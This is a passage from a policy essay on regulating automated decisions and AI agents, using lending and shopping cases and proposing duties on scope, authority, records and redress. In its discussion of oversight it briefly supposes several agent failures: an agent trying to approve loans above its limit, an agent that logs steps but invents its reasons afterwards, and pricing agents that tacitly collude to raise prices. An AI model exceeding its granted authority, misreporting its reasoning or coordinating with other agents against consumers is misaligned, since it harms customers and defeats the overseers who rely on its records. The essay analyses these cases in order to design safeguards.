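None of these sources establishes how often deployers choose a technique to avoid the rules. The Home Office may have built its tool simply to sort a backlog. Deployers could also find ways around common principles. For example, if the principles applied only to outcomes with significant effects, a deployer could split one large decision into several small ones.

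Rules leave fewer gaps when they are triggered by the effect on a person than when they depend on the type of software or on whether a human is nominally involved. But a law that covers only credit can use the same trigger, so what remains of the premise does not by itself favour one set of principles for everything.

### Three ways to regulate

The easiest way to compare the alternatives is to imagine that the lender in case A replaces its scoring model with the agent in case C.

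#### One general regime

Under one general regime, the lender has the same duties on Monday as on Sunday, though it has more to test and record. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) comes close to endorsing such a regime. It explains that the AI Act deliberately regulates AI systems, whatever their architecture, so that legislators don't have to keep updating the definition. According to the paper, the act already addresses the risks of agents in principle, but applying it to them takes dedicated analysis. ELI's 2022 principles also aim to cover all automated decisions, although their author rejects "one-size-fits-all" rules and wants the strictness of each principle to depend on the risk.

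This approach treats similar cases alike, and the lender cannot escape the rules by rebuilding its software. Its weakness is that a general law still has to decide which uses matter most. The AI Act's strictest duties for permitted systems apply to high-risk uses, which include credit scoring but not ordinary grocery shopping, so they do little for the household in case B.

#### Sector rules for any technique

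Under sector rules, a lender has to follow the same credit law whatever software it uses, and nobody needs to ask whether that software is an agent. American credit law works this way, and ELI's finding that consumer directives were nearly ready for automated contracts gives the approach some support. The regulator already knows the industry, and a refused applicant can get the reasons without having to prove anything about the software.

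However, *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* identifies a problem with these rules, which is that they mostly assume people are in control. A single agent can also work across sectors. If it books a trip, adds travel insurance and pays for both, it could come under three sets of rules within a minute, and there might be no rule in any of them about how it got its authority.

#### A separate regime for agents

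Under a separate regime, new duties begin on Monday. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) comes closest to arguing for such a regime. It argues that the AI Act, which legislators designed for conventional AI, can be ill-suited to cases where agents fail at tasks they carry out alone or criminals misuse them. It also examines the resources governments provide for enforcement and the act's reliance on industry self-regulation. The paper concludes that policymakers will have to change course soon. They could do so by amending the act, without creating a separate regime.

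ELI's model rules for digital assistants are a clearer example of separate rules, though they cover only consumer contracts. China and Singapore have also issued separate documents on agents, but these documents leave existing laws in place.

Separate rules for agents can cover matters that hardly arise for a scoring model, such as how an agent passes authority to another agent and how its user takes that authority back. But these rules require a definition of an agent. A lender could fix the order of its agent's questions, call the result a workflow and claim that the rules no longer apply.

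Combining the three approaches seems better than choosing one. Credit law is the best place to say what a refused applicant is owed, while chains of authority need rules for agents. General principles can cover duties that both would otherwise miss.

### The premises that survive

After these objections, the argument needs more modest premises:

1. In both practices, a machine gains the power to make an outcome count, with very different amounts of choice.
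2. Handing over a power makes it easier for the duties attached to it to get lost. Duties to third parties exist anyway, and the delegator cannot waive them. The technique affects how hard they are to perform.
3. The four principles help to keep those duties in place, but discrimination, accuracy and privacy need rules of their own.
4. Rules that depend on the technique or on a nominal human step leave gaps that rules based on effects can narrow.

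These premises support a shared set of principles for automated decisions and autonomous agents, with additional rules for each. A loan applicant needs a right to challenge the outcome, and no agreement between the lender and its supplier should be able to remove that right. A household can give up some of its protection, for example by letting its agent buy groceries without asking, but it also needs a way to cancel the authority of agents it has never heard of.

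## What a common set of rules would have to contain

Shared principles help a loan applicant or a household only once they become duties that a regulator or court can enforce. The rules below are an illustration based on existing laws, guidance and research. No country has adopted them, and their amounts and deadlines are invented.

### When the rules apply

The rules apply when an organisation uses software that produces or largely determines a significant outcome for someone. An outcome is significant if it does any of the following:

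- changes a person's legal position or access to credit, work, housing or public services;
- could cost one person more than £100 a year;
- could cost all the people the system affects more than £10,000 a year between them.

The third test catches small losses that add up. An agent that overpays by £1.20 on a weekly order costs a household about £62 a year. That is below the limit for one person, but 200 such households together lose more than £12,000 a year.

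This trigger does not mention agents, partly because regulators define them differently. According to National Law Review, the ICO's call for evidence covers only agents based on large language models, the technology behind chatbots. The DRCF, of which the ICO is a member, also counts other algorithms, such as recommender systems. The law firm Wiggin reports that businesses have asked regulators not to divide tools into agentic and non-agentic, and would prefer duties that depend on what a system does and how autonomous it is.

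The trigger also does not depend on whether a person approved the result. According to Chambers' account of the ICO's recruitment work, many employers did not realise they were making solely automated decisions. A deployer's own description of its process is therefore a poor test.

A chain of steps counts as one outcome. The chain begins when the software receives an application or instruction and ends when the result takes effect. It includes steps that a supplier's agent carries out. A delay within the chain is a separate outcome if it is significant in itself.

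The phrase "largely determines" would cause disputes, as it did in SCHUFA. A rule could settle most of them by presuming that the software's output determines the outcome when staff follow it in more than 90% of cases, unless the deployer proves otherwise. Staff may have good reason to follow a good system that often, but the presumption only imposes duties and does not make the system unlawful.

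### Four duties for every deployer

1. State the purpose, types of decision, resources, number of cases and end date of the delegation, and enforce limits on totals as well as on single acts.
2. Be able to trace every permission to someone who held the power, and to revoke it along with every permission that depends on it.
3. Match controls to how much of the possible harm someone could undo in time, counting the losses of everyone affected.
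4. Name an organisation, by default the deployer itself, that must explain an outcome, reconsider it and compensate people for their losses.

A statement of scope soon goes out of date if the supplier keeps adding functions. Legal 500's *Meta’s Muse And The Regulation Of AI Agents In The UK* (2026) identifies three kinds of update that can change the legal position: access to new data, a new type of action, and less human oversight. A retailer might let an agent check order status but want to assess separately whether to let it request refunds. If the contract gives the supplier a general right to update its service, the retailer may never get to make that assessment. The first duty therefore has to include a new assessment after any of these changes.

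The second duty requires someone senior enough to grant an agent its authority. According to IDM, the Governance Institute of Australia advises boards to treat deploying agents as a decision to delegate, not as a technology purchase. Permissions should not expand as they pass down the chain of delegation. The deployer and its suppliers must also agree on who may suspend an agent and what happens to actions already under way.

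Under the third duty, a deployer can choose to have a person check an action first, delay its effects or make the action easier to reverse. A reversible change may need only a log and an occasional audit. If nobody can undo the harm, a person should usually decide, with enough time to look at the case.

The fourth duty addresses a problem that six banks, including NatWest and Bank of America, raised in September 2026. PYMNTS's *Banks Say Consumers Unsure AI Agents Are on Their Side* (2026) reports their warning that liability for agents' purchases is unclear and that disputes processes leave out some of the parties involved. The banks want liability to reflect where a risk or mistake entered the system, according to InfoCom's *Έξι τράπεζες προτείνουν πέντε αρχές για ασφαλείς αγορές μέσω agentic AI* (2026). That is a fair way to divide the cost between companies, but the customer should still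 be able to claim from the named organisation first.

### How much authority the records can support

Han divides the authority of financial agents into four steps. In lending they look like this:

| Step | What the agent does |
|---|---|
| Assist | Retrieves credit data |
| Recommend | Suggests terms |
| Act with approval | Issues terms that a person has approved |
| Act autonomously | Approves, refuses or prices the loan |

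The lender needs much better evidence at the last step, even if the model is the same at every step, because nobody else can account for the refusal. Most British financial firms seem to be at the earlier steps. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) reports that in a survey by the Bank of England and the FCA, 80% of the 105 firms that answered in full had deployed agents, mostly to support decisions that people make and carry out.

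Han argues that institutions often cannot verify enough of what their agents do. He calls the shortfall the Verifiability Gap:

*gap = max(0, verification required − verification available)*

The more authority an agent has, the more fully the institution must be able to explain why it acted and reconstruct how it did so. Han considers a delegation defensible only while the institution fully meets this requirement. An institution that falls short can close the gap by keeping better records, preserving the old system, or giving the agent less authority.

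The credit experiment mentioned earlier shows that a past decision can become impossible to reproduce even with a simple model and no agent. The original model refused one applicant, but the refreshed model would have sent her application to a person. A lender that kept only the new model could neither reproduce the refusal nor properly explain it. The refresh changed the outcome for 23 of 1,937 applicants, but a check on average accuracy would have missed this because both versions predicted repayment about equally well overall.

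The supplier can cause the same problem with agents. Han gave 32 invented financial cases to four successive releases of Anthropic's Claude Opus over 185 days. The first two releases agreed on every case, but the third gave more cautious verdicts on three. The way a firm arranges its agents can also change the verdict. A single agent and a group of ten, using the same small model, agreed on only 16 of the 32 cases.

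These results show that the gap can occur, but not how common it is in real institutions. Han works alone, his samples are small, and most of his tests with several agents used models far weaker than the best available. He also measured only whether decisions could be reproduced, not whether the explanations were accurate.

Even so, they support two additions to the duty on authority. A lender should give its agent no more authority than its records can justify, and it should renew the grant whenever the model, the arrangement of agents or the records change materially. With only a yearly review, an important update could go unexamined for eleven months.

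### Duties to people who did not choose the delegation

A household can stop using a service whose agent performs badly. Lewis Silkin's *Digital Regulators Looking At Agentic Commerce* (2026) describes a survey in which 60% of consumers said they would stop using a shopping agent after one mistake. A refused loan applicant has no such choice about the lender's software. When the affected person did not choose to delegate the decision, the deployer therefore has three further duties, which no contract with its supplier can remove.

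The first rule is to give reasons. The deployer must tell the person affected that software made or shaped the outcome, which information mattered most, and what would have changed the result. For a chain of agents, the explanation must cover the step that settled the outcome, even if it came early.

The second is to let her contest the outcome. She can send new evidence to someone with the time and power to change the result. The deadline depends on how soon the harm becomes irreversible. Three working days might suit a home buyer, while a month might be enough for a dispute over a small fee.

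The deployer must also test for discrimination and, for an agent, must test the whole chain of steps. Inaccurate information or bias can spread from one step to later ones, as TLT points out in its summary of the ICO's concerns. Suppose 100 men and 100 women each have a second income that would qualify them for a loan. The agent asks 80 of the men about other income but only 60 of the women, and refuses everyone it did not ask, so it wrongly refuses 20 men and 40 women. A test that compares applicants with the same recorded income would miss this bias, because the agent never recorded the second incomes of the people it did not ask.

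Better records would not replace this test. Han stresses that an institution can fully substantiate a biased decision and can be unable to substantiate an unbiased one.

### The rules in the three cases

| | Case A: the lender's model | Case B: the household's agent | Case C: the lender's agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Each refusal | Purchases, added up across all customers | The whole chain from application to refusal |
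| Scope | Personal loans only; pause if refusals exceed 45 in the last 100 | Food and cleaning products; £100 a purchase, £300 a day | As in case A, plus fixed questions for every applicant |
| Authority | Credit committee approves each version of the model | Household grants it and can cancel every agent at once | Committee approves each agent and each material change |
| Reversibility | Application stays open for ten days after a refusal | Agent asks before large payments that nobody can recover | As in case A; an underwriter decides if records are incomplete |
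| Who answers | Lender | Service company to the household; household to the shop for valid orders | Lender, including for its suppliers' agents |
| Further duties | Reasons, challenge, discrimination tests | The same, towards people such as rejected nannies | As in case A, with tests of every step |

In case B the duties fall on the company that runs the service, because the trigger covers only organisations. The shops remain the weak point, because they need to know that they are dealing with an agent and what it may buy. The six banks plan to talk to policymakers about making disclosure of agents compulsory, according to The Straits Times' *AI shopping bots raise scam, fraud and data-privacy risks, banks warn*. If the agent's credentials also showed the fishmonger a limit of three kilos, he would have little excuse for filling an order for forty.

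### Case C from application to correction

Suppose the lender in case C uses three agents instead of one, as in an example from Han. One retrieves the applicant's records, another assesses the risk and the last decides. As before, the lender caps repayments at 40% of monthly income, and the applicant earns £2,000 from her main job and £500 from a second one, this time in a café. Her repayments would be £900.

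She applies on 1 March, and the lender tells her that software will make the decision. The retrieval agent finds the café's payments in her bank statements but lists them under "other transfers" in its summary. The risk agent receives only the summary, so it calculates that repayments would take 45% of her income. The last agent rejects her application on 2 March.

The letter she receives shows the £2,000 income and explains that she would have passed with £2,250. She sends the café's payslips on 4 March. An underwriter compares them with her bank statements, recalculates the figure as 36% and approves the loan the next day.

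| Step | What the lender records | Who can stop it | Who answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application, 1 March | Her form, the notice and the version of each agent | The applicant, by withdrawing | Head of lending |
| Retrieval, 1 March | Her bank statements and the summary | Operations staff, by suspending the agent | Lender, even if a supplier runs the agent |
| Refusal, 2 March | The income used, the calculation and the agent's authority to refuse | Head of lending, or the automatic limit on refusals | Lender, in a letter with reasons |
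| Challenge, 4 March | Her payslips and the time they arrived | Underwriter, by suspending the refusal | Named underwriter |
| Correction, 5 March | The new decision and the reason for it | The applicant, by declining the offer | Lender, which also pays for any loss |
| Search for similar cases, from 8 March | The fault, the files searched and the people contacted | Regulator, by halting the agent | Lender to applicants; supplier to lender |

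The stored summary is the most useful record here. If the supplier had updated its model on 3 March and the underwriter had then rerun the application, the new version might have listed the wages correctly and approved the loan, and the lender might have attributed the refusal to chance. The lender can see where the £500 disappeared by comparing the old summary with the bank statements.

The lender then searches its logs for other cases where regular wages were classed as "other transfers". It finds 340 affected applications, including 52 that were refused but should have been approved. It contacts all 52 people, reports the fault and requires an underwriter to approve refusals until it has tested a fix. In Han's terms, the agent drops from acting autonomously to acting with approval.

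All this depends on one applicant complaining. If the lender had instead audited 50 of 6,000 refusals at random, it would have had only about a one-in-three chance of including any of the 52.

### What regulators and companies would need to build

#### Agreement between regulators

The DRCF says that one retail assistant could raise questions for the ICO, the FCA, Ofcom and the Competition and Markets Authority at the same time. The law firm Ashurst asks which of them would act first and whether their expectations would be consistent. After Meta launched its agent Muse in the UK in November 2026, the Competition and Markets Authority announced that Meta had amended its consumer terms, and the ICO separately agreed a voluntary monitoring arrangement with the company.

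The DRCF's *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026) is a joint statement by the four regulators on how they will work together. They could go further by appointing a lead regulator for each type of outcome, such as the FCA for credit, and accepting the same set of records. They could not fully merge their decisions, because each has its own legal duties. For example, a lending agent might satisfy the FCA and still break data protection law.

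New powers may be less urgent. The FCA's chief executive, Nikhil Rathi, told a parliamentary committee in October that the regulator's priority was to make full use of its existing powers.

#### Common log formats

A chain of decisions that crosses several companies is hard to reconstruct if any one step is poorly recorded. If five companies each keep a usable record of their own step 95% of the time, and their failures are independent, all five records will exist in only about 77% of cases. Even when all five exist, nobody can combine them without common reference numbers and an agreed meaning for terms such as "refundable".

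The six banks propose auditable records of the customer's instructions, identification and intent. Their principles are voluntary and have no timetable. A company that loses disputes when the records are clear has little reason to adopt them, so legislators would probably have to make a minimum record format compulsory.

#### Incident reports

The FCA has confirmed that its rules on reporting major incidents will extend to significant AI failures and near-misses. For example, the lender might report an agent that tried to approve loans above its limit, even though the software blocked every attempt. The FCA could learn little from a single blocked attempt, but similar reports from six lenders using the same model would suggest a common fault.

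Companies should report early, with partial information if necessary, as OpenAI's delay over the Medicare portal showed. They also need to tell the affected people, because a report to the regulator does not help an applicant who still thinks her income was too low.

#### Redress for many people

Many American mortgage lenders depend on the same few automated underwriting systems. Han examined over 24 million mortgage applications from 2019 to 2023 in the six states that reported the most. Each year, two systems evaluated between 78% and 90% of the applications that went through automated underwriting. He presents this as evidence of shared dependence and did not find that either system had failed. But a fault in one could affect customers of thousands of lenders.

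Individual complaints would be a slow remedy for such a fault. A regulator should be able to order every affected lender to search its records, correct the decisions and pay compensation without waiting for claims. In financial services, the FCA can already require firms to set up redress schemes. Regulators in other sectors would need a similar power, along with a way to make the supplier contribute.

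### What the rules would cost

Suppose the records, tests and reviews cost £30,000 a year whatever the size of the deployer. A lender with 200,000 applications a week would pay about 0.3p per application, and one with 200 a week would pay £2.88. A letting agency that screens 300 tenants a year would pay £100 per tenant, and would probably stop using the software or ignore the rules.

Firms told the DRCF that existing privacy requirements can take a long time to work through, and that small organisations, start-ups and sole traders particularly need guidance. But a refused tenant needs a home just as much when the letting agency is small, so small firms should not be exempt. Instead, suppliers should do the work that is the same for all their customers, such as keeping logs and testing for discrimination. A small letting agency has too few applicants for a meaningful statistical test. It would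 remain responsible for its own settings and for answering complaints.

Large firms face burdens too. Han expects good record-keeping to make institutions slower and less flexible and to require storage, though he did not measure how much. Firms may be unable to preserve old versions of a model if the supplier controls them. During his experiments, Anthropic's newest model did not accept a setting that makes outputs more repeatable. A lender in that position would have to delegate less to AI or run a possibly less capable model on its own computers.

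#### Paperwork without control

A deployer could also comply formally while controlling very little. To measure how well an institution can explain a decision, Han multiplies the share of steps recorded by how faithfully the records reflect what the system did. An agent that logs every step but invents its reasons afterwards would score zero.

Good test results can mislead as well. In one of Han's experiments, a small model gave identical answers and records every time it assessed the same 32 real credit applications. It approved all 32, including 12 that an earlier credit model had refused. It would have passed an inspection that checked only for consistency.

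Regulators could reduce this risk by testing what a deployer can do instead of reading its written policies. For example, they might choose 20 past refusals at random and give a lender one working day to reconstruct them. They could also ask the lender to revoke an agent's permission, then measure how long the agents further down the chain keep working. These tests cost money, but they are harder to pass with a well-written policy alone.

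### Where the rules still fail

#### Agents from several deployers

The rules assume that a particular deployer is responsible for each harmful outcome. Suppose three shops each let an agent set the price of detergent, with permission to match competitors. Each agent learns that when it cuts its price, the others follow, so all three stop cutting prices. Over two months the price rises from £4 to £5. Every change is within scope, every permission is traceable, and any shop can reverse its own price changes in seconds.

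The DRCF warns that a network of agents can cause harm even if each agent seems harmless. Competition law offers some help, because the UK's competition authority holds that the ban on cartels applies to businesses' algorithms, according to National Law Review's *AI and Consumer Markets*. But an unlawful arrangement is hard to prove when nobody agreed to anything and the agents only reacted to public prices.

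One shop's logs would show little, so someone would have to compare the logs of all three. The shops should not do this themselves, because exchanging pricing data could help them coordinate. A regulator could collect the logs, but it would first need a reason to suspect these three shops among thousands. Even if the regulator proved the effect, the rules do not settle which shop should refund the extra pound a shopper paid.

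#### Agents run by private individuals

Case B fits the rules because a company runs the shopping agent. If the household instead runs a free model on its own computer, there is no organisation to name. Nobody else keeps logs, tests for bias or handles complaints, and the household may have changed the model so much that its developer cannot fairly answer for it.

The ICO and the competition authority advise people who use agents to start with the most limited mode, connect few accounts and check permissions regularly, as Malcolm explains. This protects careful users, but not the friends whose messages an agent reads or the nannies it rejects.

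Extending every duty to individuals would go too far. A parent who turns down nine nannies in person generally owes them no written reasons, and few households could test an agent for discrimination. It is more realistic to have the services an agent needs limit what it can do. A card issuer can enforce a daily spending limit, and a website that matches nannies with families can stop one account from automatically rejecting hundreds of people. These limits would not affect an agent that only reads messages and advises its owner, because it needs neither service.
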